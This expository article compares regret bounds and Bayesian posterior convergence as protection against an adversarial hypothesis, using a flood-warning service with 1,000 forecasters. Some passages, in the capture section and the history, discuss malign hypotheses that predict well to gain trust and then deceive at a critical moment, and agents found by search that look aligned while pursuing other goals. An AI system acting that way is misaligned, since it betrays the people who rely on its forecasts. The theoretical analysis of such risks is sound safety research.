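# Regret bounds and Bayesian posteriors as protection against adversarial hypotheses

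## Two ways to weigh competing hypotheses

Prediction with expert advice and Bayesian inference are two mathematical theories of how to combine many competing hypotheses into one forecast. A hypothesis here is any rule that issues a prediction each round, which online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies prediction one observation at a time, calls an "expert". In both theories, the learner gives every hypothesis a weight, compares its predictions with what happens, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted well. Both also have theorems about how badly the combined forecast can do. These theorems interest researchers who worry that a single hypothesis that is malicious, or merely far too sure of itself, could end up steering the learner.

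For example, a flood-warning service might collect forecasts for one river town from 1,000 forecasters, a mix of hydrologists, weather companies and computer programs. At the start, it has no reason to prefer any of them. Each evening, every forecaster gives a probability that the river will flood the next day. The service combines these into a single probability and sounds the sirens if it is at least 10 per cent. One forecaster may be waiting for a day of severe flooding, when it wants the sirens to stay silent. The service does not know which forecaster that is, or whether there is one at all.

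### The prediction game

Both theories describe the same repeated game. One round goes as follows:

1. Every hypothesis states its prediction.
2. The learner combines the predictions, using the weights that the hypotheses currently hold, and announces a prediction of its own.
3. The outcome arrives.
4. The learner and every hypothesis each incur a loss, a number that grows with the error.
5. The learner raises the weights of hypotheses with small losses relative to those with large ones, and the next round begins.

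In the game, a hypothesis can arrive at its prediction by any method. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) describes an algorithm that is virtually identical to Bayes' rule, except mainly that its experts need not follow any fixed strategy. For example, an expert may use a physical model for one prediction and a coin toss for the next.

The outcomes are equally unrestricted. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the subject with a guessing game in which an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. A statistical model of the adversary doesn't help, because the adversary can change its behavior as soon as the player acts on the model. *Combining strategies efficiently* (Koolen, 2011) likewise treats the outcomes as the moves of a second player who wants only to frustrate the learner.

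In this literature, "adversary" usually means whatever determines the outcomes, which in the example would be the river, whereas the flood service has to worry about a saboteur among its own forecasters. The theory covers that case too, because its guarantee holds for any set of experts, a point *Robust Online Learning* (2026) stresses. The guarantee holds even if every expert is a saboteur, although it then offers very little protection.

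### Losses and weights

The simplest way to score forecasts is the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes. If the river floods, a forecaster who said "no flood" incurs a loss of 1, and one who said "flood" incurs 0. For probability forecasts, the usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a forecast of 30 per cent rain and 70 per cent sunshine. The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2 nats, if it rains, and about 0.36 nats if the sun shines.

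The two losses differ in how heavily they penalize misplaced confidence. The 0–1 loss is at most 1 per round, while log loss is unbounded. If a flood comes, a forecaster who gave it a 2 per cent chance incurs a log loss of 3.9 nats, one who gave it 0.01 per cent incurs 9.2, and one who ruled it out incurs an infinite loss. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) calls log loss arguably the most fundamental choice because of its ties to probability, betting and data compression, but warns that even one round of poor prediction can produce a large loss.

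Neither measure, in its plain form, reflects how much harm an error does to the town, because both count a flooded cellar and a flooded district as one flood each. A learner can account for this with a loss function that gives some errors more weight than others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a patient with a 10 per cent chance of cancer. If missing a cancer does a hundred times as much harm as treating a healthy patient, it is right to treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. The service sets a low threshold for the sirens for the same reason.

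The prior weight of a hypothesis is the share of trust it has before any data arrive. In the flood service, each forecaster has a prior weight of 1/1,000. The mixture is the average of all the predictions, weighted by each hypothesis's current weight. If 999 forecasters put the chance of a flood tomorrow at 1 per cent and one puts it at 90 per cent, the mixture at the prior weights is 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 1.1 per cent. That is too low to set off the sirens.

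Now suppose that the river floods. Bayes' rule computes the posterior, the weights after the data have had their say:

new weight = old weight × (probability the hypothesis gave to the outcome) ÷ (probability the mixture gave to the outcome)

The lone forecaster's weight jumps from 0.1 per cent to 8.3 per cent. If all 1,000 forecasters repeat their forecasts that evening, the mixture forecast is 8.4 per cent, still just below the level that triggers the sirens. A second flood raises the lone forecaster's weight to 89 per cent, and from then on the service more or less repeats that forecaster's forecasts.

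A learner could instead use maximum a posteriori (MAP) prediction, which ignores the average and follows only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. After the first flood, the lone forecaster holds 8.3 per cent of the weight, while each of the others holds about 0.09 per cent. A learner using MAP prediction would therefore announce 90 per cent and sound the sirens, while one using the mixture would not. MAP prediction happens to be right in this story, but it bases the whole decision on one forecaster, even though forecasters with more than nine-tenths of the weight disagree.

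Following a leader has another weakness. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* demonstrates it with two forecasters, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. If the outcomes alternate in the right order, a learner that follows whichever forecaster has the better record so far errs in all T rounds, while the better of the two forecasters errs in only about half. Most of the theory therefore works with learners that spread weight across forecasters, either by averaging their predictions or by picking one at random with probabilities that match the weights.

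### Two promises

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. If a forecasting service makes 20 mistakes in a year and its best forecaster makes 12, the service's regret is 8. Regret is measured against the best hypothesis because, without assumptions about how the data arise, the outcomes may be impossible to predict, so no learner can guarantee a small total loss. A learner can still guarantee a total loss close to that of the best hypothesis.

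A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret that holds for every possible sequence of data. For log loss and a mixture that starts from equal weights, the limit is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, regardless of the number of rounds. For 1,000 forecasters, that is 6.908 nats. In the run of floods above, the service's total loss exceeds the lone forecaster's by 6.79 nats after two floods. After a third flood with the same forecasts, the gap is 6.906 nats, and further floods cannot push it past the limit.

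Under 0–1 loss, the upper bound on regret rises slowly with time. *Robust Online Learning* gives it as a constant times the square root of T ln N, for T rounds and N experts, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Koolen works out the best possible guarantee almost exactly for a small case with two forecasters, one that always says yes and one that always says no. Against the worst adversary over 365 days, a learner can keep its expected regret to about 7.6 mistakes, but no lower. That adversary chooses each day's outcome by tossing a fair coin.

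The Bayesian guarantee is about the truth, so it requires realizability, the assumption that the process generating the data is among the hypotheses and has a prior weight above zero. Suppose a river has a 5 per cent chance of flooding each day. The problem is realizable if one of the forecasters always says 5 per cent. If every forecaster always says either 1 per cent or 90 per cent, it is not realizable, and statisticians call this misspecification.

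Given realizability, the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter state a precise version using the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far the mixture's probabilities lie from the true ones and equals zero only when they agree. The expected sum of this distance over infinitely many rounds is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For a prior weight of 1/1,000, the bound is again 6.91. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero.

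Both guarantees contain the same number because Bayes' rule is a special case of exponential weights, the standard method for expert advice, which multiplies each weight by exp(−learning rate × loss) after every round. With log loss and a learning rate of 1, exponential weights becomes Bayes' rule. Cesa-Bianchi, Helmbold and Panizza (1998), in *On Bayes Methods for On-Line Boolean Prediction*, used this overlap. They designed their algorithms with probabilistic assumptions as a guide, then proved mistake bounds that hold for any sequence, whether or not the assumptions are true. Hutter (2004), in *Online Prediction*, compared the best bounds from the two traditions and found that both have the form of the square root of loss times complexity.

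The two guarantees therefore often apply to the same algorithm, but under different conditions. The service's regret bound always holds, while the Bayesian theorem holds only if one of its forecasters is right about the river. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that without this condition, total loss is still bounded relative to each forecaster, but the posterior may oscillate forever and the probabilities may be poorly calibrated, so that floods given a 10 per cent chance happen more or less often than one time in ten.

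### Where the two theories came from

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published the most ambitious form of the Bayesian approach, a theory of inductive inference whose hypotheses include all computable predictors. Its prior, called the universal prior or Solomonoff prior, gives more weight to shorter programs. Regret has separate roots in statistics and game theory. Orabona traces the idea to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, and its use in repeated games to Hannan in 1957. Nick Littlestone, Manfred Warmuth and Volodymyr Vovk developed the modern form of expert advice around 1990, and Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire later added the version known as Hedge. Both approaches later came together in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might give a great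 deal of weight to hypotheses with aims of their own, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later worked out this argument with examples.

### Capture, and three ways to reach it

Capture is the state in which one bad hypothesis decides what the learner outputs at a moment that matters. The hypothesis does not need all the weight to do this, and the share it needs depends on the decision. Suppose that flood sirens sound when the mixture's forecast reaches 10 per cent. If a flood is coming, the honest forecasters all say 60 per cent, and a saboteur says 0, the saboteur needs more than five-sixths of the weight to keep the sirens silent. Causing a false alarm takes much less. If the honest forecasters say 0.1 per cent and the saboteur says 100, just under a tenth of the weight is enough. Under MAP prediction, the saboteur needs only the largest weight, which among 1,000 nearly equal rivals may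 be barely above 0.1 per cent.

An overconfident hypothesis can reach capture without being adversarial. Suppose that 999 forecasters put the chance of a flood at 2 per cent every day and one puts it at 0.01 per cent. Each dry day moves a little weight to that one forecaster, and after 344 dry days in a row it holds more than half. A flood would then divide its weight, relative to the others, by 200, but until that happens its overconfident estimate dominates the forecast. If the chance really is 2 per cent each day, independently of the day before, the probability of such a run is about one in a thousand. On a river whose floods come in clusters, it may be an ordinary dry year. Part of the protection against overconfidence therefore comes from realizability, and it weakens when none of the forecasters describes the river correctly.

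An adversarial hypothesis is less dangerous if it often makes misleading predictions, provided the learner sees the outcomes. Each time it assigns 10 per cent probability to what happens and an accurate hypothesis assigns 90 per cent, its weight relative to the accurate hypothesis falls by a factor of nine. Three such predictions reduce its relative weight by a factor of 729.

The hardest case is a fully malign hypothesis, which predicts well to gain weight, then errs deliberately when the error serves some aim. Demski and Garrabrant explain how one could arise without anybody planting it. A search through a space of possibilities rich enough to contain agents may find one whose goals differ from the searcher's, and such an agent has a reason to look aligned.

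Suppose that the patient forecaster copies the service's most accurate forecaster for ten years. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only by the probabilities they gave, so the ratio of the two forecasters' weights is the same after 3,650 days as it was at the start. If they began with equal weight and the other forecasters' weights have become negligible, each now holds half. On the day of the flood, the accurate forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance, the patient one gives 0, the mixture gives 30, and the sirens sound. The patient forecaster can prevent the warning only if it began with more than five times the accurate one's weight, or if at least six forecasters use the same strategy. Much of the argument about malign hypotheses concerns the prior because ten years of data don't change these odds. If the patient forecaster does succeed, it loses all its weight under Bayes' rule the next morning,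 and the 0–1 loss records one mistake.

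## Worst-case theorems: what a regret bound guarantees

For log loss, the regret bound follows from a single inequality. Let h be any hypothesis and w(h) its prior weight. The mixture gives some probability to a whole run of data, such as ten years of floods and dry days. That probability is a sum with one term per hypothesis: its prior weight times the probability it gave to the run. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for h:

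mixture's probability for the data ≥ w(h) × h's probability for the data

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses and reverses the inequality:

mixture's total loss ≤ h's total loss + ln(1/w(h))

The argument requires no assumption about where the data came from or how the hypotheses arrived at their predictions. In *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, Koolen and de Rooij (2013) allow for experts that conspire to make prediction as hard as possible, and even for experts with access to future data. They also point out that the mixture never does better than the best hypothesis, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The mixture's regret therefore lies between 0 and ln(1/w).

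The flood service forecasts one day at a time, and Bayes' rule ensures that its daily probabilities multiply to the mixture's probability for the whole run. In the earlier example, one forecaster gave each of two floods a 90 per cent chance and the other 999 gave each 1 per cent. The service's forecasts were 1.089 per cent before the first flood and 8.355 per cent before the second, which multiply to about 0.00091. The weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities for both floods occurring is the same, 0.001 × 0.9² + 0.999 × 0.01².

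*Competing with Gaussian linear experts* shows that the mixture's total loss exactly equals minus the logarithm of the weighted average of exp(−total loss) over all hypotheses. The bound comes from dropping all but one term of that average, so it is nearly exact once one hypothesis has far outperformed the rest.

### One algorithm with two guarantees

Exponential weights with log loss and a learning rate of 1 is Bayes' rule. If a hypothesis gave probability p to the outcome, its log loss is −ln p, so exponential weights multiplies its weight by exp(ln p), which is p. Bayes' rule multiplies by the same p and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The two methods therefore make identical forecasts in every round if they start from the same weights.

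They differ only in what they can prove about those forecasts, because the Bayesian theorem needs realizability and the regret bound does not. For Koolen and de Rooij, the prior weight w(h) sets how much extra loss the learner will accept relative to h, and does not express a belief.

### An honest minority

The bound on the extra loss depends only on the prior weight of the hypothesis used for comparison. Suppose liars hold 99.9 per cent of the prior and a single honest forecaster holds the remaining 0.1 per cent. The service's total log loss then exceeds the honest forecaster's by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, over any number of days. This bound holds however many liars there are and whether or not they coordinate. Each tenfold cut in the honest forecaster's prior weight adds 2.3 nats, so a weight of one in a million would give a bound of 13.8 nats.

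This protection comes from updating the weights. Koolen and de Rooij also describe a mixture whose weights never change. If the liars give zero probability to whatever happens, a service with fixed weights loses 6.9 nats more than the honest forecaster every day. Under Bayes' rule, it loses that amount only on the first day, because the liars then have no weight left. Liars who mix truth with falsehood can spread this loss over many days, but the total is still at most 6.9 nats more than the honest forecaster's.

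*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) gives a version of exponential weights that lets the service keep admitting unknown forecasters. The regret bound for each forecaster, counted from the day it joined, does not depend on how many others join later. For a forecaster among the first 1,000, the bound is at most 9.2 nats over 10,000 days, even if a million saboteurs join in the meantime.

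The regret bound is smaller when several forecasters are good. If 100 of the 1,000 are honest, they together hold a tenth of the prior, and the service's loss exceeds that of the honest group's mixture by at most 2.3 nats. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) discusses bounds of this kind for bounded losses. These bounds compare the learner with the best-performing fraction ε of the experts and contain ln(1/ε) in place of the usual logarithm of the number of experts.

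### A continuum of hypotheses

Many Bayesian models have infinitely many hypotheses. For instance, a logistic regression might compute the probability of flooding from a weighted sum of rainfall and the upstream river level, and each setting of the coefficients is a separate hypothesis. A prior spread smoothly over all settings gives each one a prior weight w of zero, so ln(1/w) is infinite and the simple bound is useless.

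Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, got around this by comparing the mixture with a small cloud of settings around the best one. The mixture's loss is at most the average loss within the cloud plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cloud and the prior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. A tight cloud performs almost as well as its centre but differs greatly from the prior, while a wide cloud has the opposite problem. Kakade and Ng chose the width that minimizes the sum of the two costs. With n coefficients, a prior variance of 1 and inputs of length at most 1, the regret of Bayesian logistic regression relative to a setting θ is at most

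½‖θ‖² + (n/2) ln(1 + T/n)

For ten coefficients and 10,000 days, the second term of the regret bound is 34.5 nats. It grows only with the logarithm of time, even if an adversary picks the data. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, there is also a proof that no other forecasting method has a better worst case.

Kakade and Ng's bounds for MAP prediction are weaker than those for the mixture. In logistic regression with a fairly narrow prior, the MAP learner's loss is at most four times that of the best setting, plus terms similar to those above. When the best setting loses 1,000 nats, that allows for 4,000, whereas the bound for the mixture allows little more than 1,000. For linear regression, they showed that MAP prediction can fall far behind the best fixed setting. Their adversary supplies T rounds with a tiny input and an outcome of 1, then a single round with a large input and an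 outcome of 0. The MAP learner's total squared-error loss is at least 3T/8, against T/4 for the best fixed setting, and about a third of the MAP learner's loss comes from the final round. They attribute this to MAP prediction not accounting for the uncertainty in its forecasts.

### Losses between 0 and 1

A town that counts missed floods and false alarms needs a bound for the 0–1 loss, or for other losses between 0 and 1. The usual algorithm is Hedge, which is exponential weights applied to such losses. Each day, the service picks one forecaster at random, with probabilities proportional to the current weights, and follows its advice. After the outcome is known, the service multiplies each forecaster's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate.

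De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give a short proof of the bound. It goes through an intermediate quantity, the mix loss:

1. Define the mix loss of a day as −(1/η) ln(weighted average of exp(−η × loss)). With log loss and η = 1, this is exactly the log loss of the Bayesian mixture.
2. Add up the mix losses. As with log loss, all but one term of the final average can go, so the total is at most the best forecaster's loss plus (ln N)/η, for N forecasters.
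3. Compare the mix loss with Hedge's expected loss. A standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that the expected loss is larger by at most η/8 a day.
4. Over T days, the expected regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A low learning rate makes the first term large, because the service takes a long time to abandon bad forecasters. A high rate makes the second term large, because the service overreacts to chance. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

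expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

For 1,000 forecasters over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, this limits total regret to about 186, or 0.019 a day. The corresponding learning rate is 0.074, so one mistake removes only about 7 per cent of a forecaster's weight, before rescaling, even if it happens on the day of a catastrophe. Hedge therefore penalises a mistake much less than Bayes' rule, under which a forecaster who rules out something that then happens loses all its weight.

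The formula for η requires the service to know in advance how long it will operate. If it doesn't, it can guess and restart with double the guess whenever that time runs out, or it can lower the rate gradually. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), a rate of 2√(ln N / t) on day t keeps regret below √(T ln N) for every T at once. In the example, using this rate raises the regret bound from 186 to 263.

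### Why no algorithm can do much better

The square root is unavoidable. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows this with an adversary that tosses a fair coin for each forecaster every day to decide whether its loss is 0 or 1. Whatever the service does, its expected total loss over 10,000 days is 5,000. The best of the 1,000 forecasters in hindsight will have lost less, purely by luck. As the numbers of forecasters and days grow, the expected gap between the average and the luckiest approaches √(T ln N / 2), which matches Hedge's upper bound, including the constant. For 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 days, the gap is about 162 and the upper bound is 186.

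None of the forecasters in this construction has any skill. If the textbook compared against the forecaster that is best in expectation, the regret would be zero, since they are all equally good. So a large part of the 186 is an allowance for luck. The adversary in Koolen's two-forecaster game was also a coin. The exact answer for that game over 365 days was 7.6 mistakes, while the general formula gives 11.2, so the bound is somewhat loose with few forecasters.

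### When regret can stay constant

The regret bound is constant for log loss but grows with √T for 0–1 loss. The difference comes from step 3 of the proof, where the learner's log loss equals the mix loss, so no gap accumulates. A loss is mixable at rate η if, for any forecasts and any weights, there is a single prediction whose loss is no greater than the mix loss, whatever the outcome. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) recounts Vovk's central theorem that if a loss is mixable, his Aggregating Algorithm keeps regret below (ln N)/η forever. Vovk also proved the converse, that constant regret is possible only for mixable losses.

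The difference appears with just two equally weighted forecasters, one certain that the river will flood and the other certain that it will not.

| Loss | Learning rate | Mix loss | Lowest loss the learner can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693, by forecasting 50 per cent |
| Squared loss | 2 | 0.283 | 0.250, by forecasting 50 per cent |
| 0–1 loss | 1 | 0.380 | 0.500, by tossing a coin |

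With log loss and squared loss, the learner can hedge by predicting an intermediate probability, but with 0–1 loss it must answer yes or no, and even a coin toss has an expected loss above the mix loss. Lowering the learning rate narrows this gap but doesn't close it. For squared loss, the theorem limits total regret to at most (ln 1,000)/2, or about 3.5, regardless of the number of days.

The loss from the siren decision resembles the 0–1 loss, because the decision switches abruptly when the forecast reaches 10 per cent. A constant bound on log loss therefore does not give a constant bound on the harm from wrong siren decisions. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, studied how well one forecaster can serve many users with different proper losses, which are losses for which reporting the true probability is optimal. Their algorithm simultaneously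 achieves constant regret for log loss and squared loss and regret of about √T for the 0–1 loss. It also covers every mixable proper loss at once, with regret that grows roughly as the cube root of T, which they proved is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

The same authors proved that no such guarantee exists for all bounded proper losses at once, even with only two hypotheses. For every forecasting algorithm, there are data and a loss for which the expected regret is at least T/12, or 833 over 10,000 days. The proof relies on losses that jump at a threshold, which can be anywhere. A service can have a √T guarantee for the sirens if it designs its algorithm for their 10 per cent threshold, but it cannot promise the same to every school and dam operator in the region if they can choose any threshold.

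### Between random and adversarial data

The √T bound covers the worst case, and real data are often easier. De Rooij and colleagues show that following the leader has a regret no larger than the number of times the leader changes. When the days are independent and one forecaster is better on average than the others, the leader changes only finitely often, so following the leader has constant regret. Standard versions of Hedge may still have a regret that grows with √T on the same data. On adversarial data, however, following the leader can have a regret of about T/2.

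De Rooij and colleagues therefore derive the learning rate from the data. Their AdaHedge algorithm keeps a running total of the gaps between Hedge's loss and the mix loss, and uses ln N divided by that total as the rate. The rate starts at infinity, where Hedge is the same as following the leader, and falls only as the gaps accumulate. A second algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between AdaHedge and following the leader. Its regret is at most a constant factor times the smaller of the leader method's regret and AdaHedge's worst-case bound. *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* (Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu, 2024) reduces that factor to about 1.58 on every sequence and shows that no algorithm can get below 1.43. Its method treats the choice of when to stop following the leader as a ski-rental problem, in which a skier who rents equipment by the day must decide when to buy.

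Other bounds shrink when one forecaster is very good. *Robust Online Learning* includes a bound of order √(L ln N) + ln N, where L is an upper limit on the best forecaster's total loss. If the best forecaster makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 days, √(L ln N) is 26, while √(T ln N) is 263. The regret bounds in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) shrink both in this case and when even the best forecaster is wrong almost every day. That paper is mainly about data that are random except where an adversary has tampered with them.

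Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, defined a range of cases between random and adversarial data. In one of their examples, an adversary chooses which of several fixed random sources produces each observation. A river, for instance, might have a few weather regimes that arrive in the worst possible order. They measured difficulty by how many forecasters could be the best on some day and how much worse the others do. Hedge with a gradually falling learning rate is optimal at both ends of the range, but they proved that it is not optimal in between unless someone tunes it with advance knowledge of the data. Their algorithm, Meta-CARE, achieves the best possible regret rate across the whole range without that knowledge.

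This adaptability can weaken the worst-case guarantee. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) presents a variant of Hedge with constant regret when the losses come from a game between learners. For arbitrary losses, its regret bound is 9√(T ln N), which is about 2,365 in the flood example, nearly 13 times the bound for plain Hedge. The variant's actual worst-case regret may be lower, since this is only an upper bound.

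*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that plain Hedge offers no explicit safety guarantee relative to a chosen baseline, such as the method the town already uses. Under log loss, the service can get one by giving the baseline half the prior, which limits the service's extra loss over the baseline to 0.7 nats. With Hedge at the learning rate above, the same prior lowers the bound on extra loss over the baseline only from 186 to 102, because the term ηT/8 does not depend on the prior.

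### Rare and very large losses

All the bounds for Hedge so far assume that no day's loss exceeds 1. If the worst day can be 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the service can divide all losses by 1,000 to meet this assumption. But the ceiling is then 186,000 in the original units, far more than the loss from a single catastrophe, so the bounds don't rule one out.

Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, dropped the upper limit on losses altogether. They assumed only that extreme losses are rare enough for a certain average to stay finite, namely the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + ε, with ε between 0 and 1. If θ is a limit on that average, the best achievable regret is of the order of

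(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε))

With ε = 1, this is the familiar √T rate. With ε = ½ and θ = 1, the expression rises from 263 to 884 for the flood service, before constant factors. Shibukawa and Ito also found a weakness in earlier algorithms for this setting. Those algorithms leave a rare, huge loss out of the weight update but still let it inflate the scale that controls later updates, so they learn too slowly afterwards. Shibukawa and Ito's main algorithm avoids this and achieves the optimal rate without needing ε or θ in advance. However, the result concerns expected regret over the whole period, and one terrible day may account for most of it.

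### What the bound leaves open

Forecasts can have low regret and still be bad. If the best of the 1,000 forecasters errs on 4,000 days out of 10,000, Hedge's guarantee allows up to 4,186 expected mistakes. The best single forecaster may also be a poor standard of comparison, because one forecaster might excel during snowmelt and another during summer storms, with neither doing well over the full year.

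Koolen and de Rooij address this by giving prior weight to whole schedules of which expert to follow when. The same one-line proof then applies, with each schedule as a hypothesis. If the service spreads its prior evenly over every schedule that switches among the 1,000 forecasters exactly three times in 10,000 days, its log loss exceeds that of the best schedule by at most about 53 nats. Standard algorithms for hidden Markov models, which track a changing unseen state, can do this kind of calculation efficiently without listing every schedule.

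A bound on the total does not limit when the losses occur, either. All 6.9 nats in the log-loss bound can fall on one day, as can up to 1 of Hedge's 186, since its loss is limited to 1 a day. No theorem in this section limits the extra loss on a particular day to the average of 0.019 (186 divided by 10,000 days).

A large weight is not evidence that a hypothesis is true. In the coin-toss example, where the regret bound holds, the luckiest forecaster makes about 162 fewer mistakes than an average one. Hedge, with its learning rate of 0.074, therefore gives it roughly 170,000 times as much weight, although its record is due to chance alone and its next forecast is no better than any other forecaster's.

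## Theorems about posteriors: when updating finds the truth and when it does not

Unlike regret bounds, Bayesian theorems can justify trusting a hypothesis that has a large weight. But they require realizability, which means that one of the hypotheses must be true.

### Solomonoff's bound

Solomonoff's convergence bound is the ceiling of ln(1/w) on the expected total of the mixture's errors, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a version for any countable set of hypotheses. If the true chance of a flood is p and the mixture's forecast is m, the day's error, in squared Hellinger distance, is

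(√m − √p)² + (√(1 − m) − √(1 − p))²

The proof of the bound has three steps:

1. By the mixture bound, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w) on any data.
2. The average of this excess over data drawn from the truth is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which splits into one term for each day.
3. Each day's term is at least as large as that day's squared Hellinger distance, so the distances also sum to at most ln(1/w).

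For a prior weight of 1/1,000, the limit is 6.9. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 60 per cent but the mixture's forecast is 5 per cent, so the sirens stay silent. The error that day is 0.42, and the expected number of days with an error at least this large is at most 16. If the forecast is 1 per cent when the true chance is 5 per cent, the error is 0.016, and the limit on the expected number of such days rises to 440. The actual total error can exceed its expected value, but Hutter shows that the probability of its exceeding ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), which is 0.7 per cent for c = 10.

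The bound also covers decisions in which some errors are worse than others, such as when to sound the sirens. Suppose losses are scaled so that the worst possible error counts as 1, and compare the Bayesian service's total expected loss with that of a service that knows the true probabilities. The square roots of these two totals differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is 3.7 here. If the fully informed service has an expected loss of 100, the Bayesian one has an expected loss of at most 188.

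With the universal prior, the limit becomes K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. In Hutter's example, a learner sees the same picture over and over, and describing the picture takes a million bits. The bound allows up to about a million errors, although any sensible learner would expect the same picture after seeing it a few times. Hutter therefore gives a second bound for the universal prior. It limits the errors still to come, and it is small once the past data contain most of the information about the true process. He knew of no equivalent for other priors.

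None of these totals limits the error on a particular day. If every hypothesis treats the days as independent, with fixed probabilities, Hutter bounds the expected error on day n by a quantity proportional to 1/n. For the universal prior he could prove only a weak daily bound. Under that prior, a learner that has seen the sun rise every day gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 1,048,576 than on most days around it, because that number is 2 to the power of 20 and a short program can specify it. The learner can't give failure a high probability on many days, because those probabilities add up to a finite total.

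### Why the truth keeps its weight

Even a true hypothesis loses weight on some days. If the river has a 5 per cent chance of flooding and the mixture says 1 per cent, a dry day favours the mixture and reduces the true hypothesis's weight by about 4 per cent. A long run of unlucky outcomes could in principle reduce that weight almost to zero.

The inverse of the posterior weight shows how unlikely that is. Each day, Bayes' rule multiplies this inverse by the mixture's probability for the outcome divided by the true hypothesis's. On a dry day, that factor is 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and on a flood day it is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The average, using the true probabilities, is

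0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

The true probabilities cancel, leaving the mixture's probabilities, which sum to 1 for any mixture. So the inverse posterior of the truth does not rise in expectation. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, and a supermartingale is one whose expected next value is no higher than its current value.

*A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) recounts Ville's 1939 result that a supermartingale with a lower bound has only a small chance of ever reaching a high threshold. If the supermartingale is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches C times its starting value is at most 1/C. This bound covers all times at once, so it is stronger than the usual inequality for a single moment. Applied to the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight,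 it implies that the chance of this weight ever falling below δ times its prior value is at most δ. If the prior weight is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the weight ever falls below 0.00001.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, turn this into a statistical method. After each observation, they form the set of hypotheses whose posterior weight is more than α times their prior weight. The truth stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − α, so an analyst can check the results after every observation and stop at any point. In one example, with an urn of 650 green balls and 350 red ones, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that most of the balls were green. A very poor prior makes the set wider, but the guarantee still holds.

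This means that liars can't make the flood service abandon the true hypothesis, however many there are and however well they coordinate, as long as they commit to their forecasts before the outcome is known. A saboteur who knew each day's outcome in advance could assign it 100 per cent probability every time, and would soon take nearly all the weight from a true hypothesis whose forecast is 5 per cent. The regret bound would still hold, but the inverse-posterior argument would not.

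The true hypothesis may keep its posterior weight without having the highest, which matters for MAP prediction. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that error bounds typically grow like ln(1/w) for the mixture and like 1/w for MAP prediction, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If w is 0.001, ln(1/w) is about 7 and 1/w is 1,000. The paper's learner keeps a shortlist of leading hypotheses. With the same prior weight and a cut-off of 0.00001, the true hypothesis stays on the list forever with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

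### Accurate forecasts without a known truth

Under realizability, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, both for the next day and for every event further ahead. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, trace this to a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, and call it strong merger with the truth. The posterior still may not settle on the true hypothesis, because two hypotheses may differ at first but give identical forecasts from some day onwards, and later data can't separate them. Likewise, data can't separate the saboteur who copies the best forecaster for ten years from that forecaster until the day of the betrayal.

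Forecasts can also converge in continuous models where the posterior does not. Sancetta's *Universality of Bayesian Predictions* (2012) shows that Bayesian forecasts do well if the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, where a neighbourhood contains the hypotheses whose forecasts are nearly as good as the truth's. He points out that this mild condition is not enough to make the posterior concentrate on the truth.

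### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

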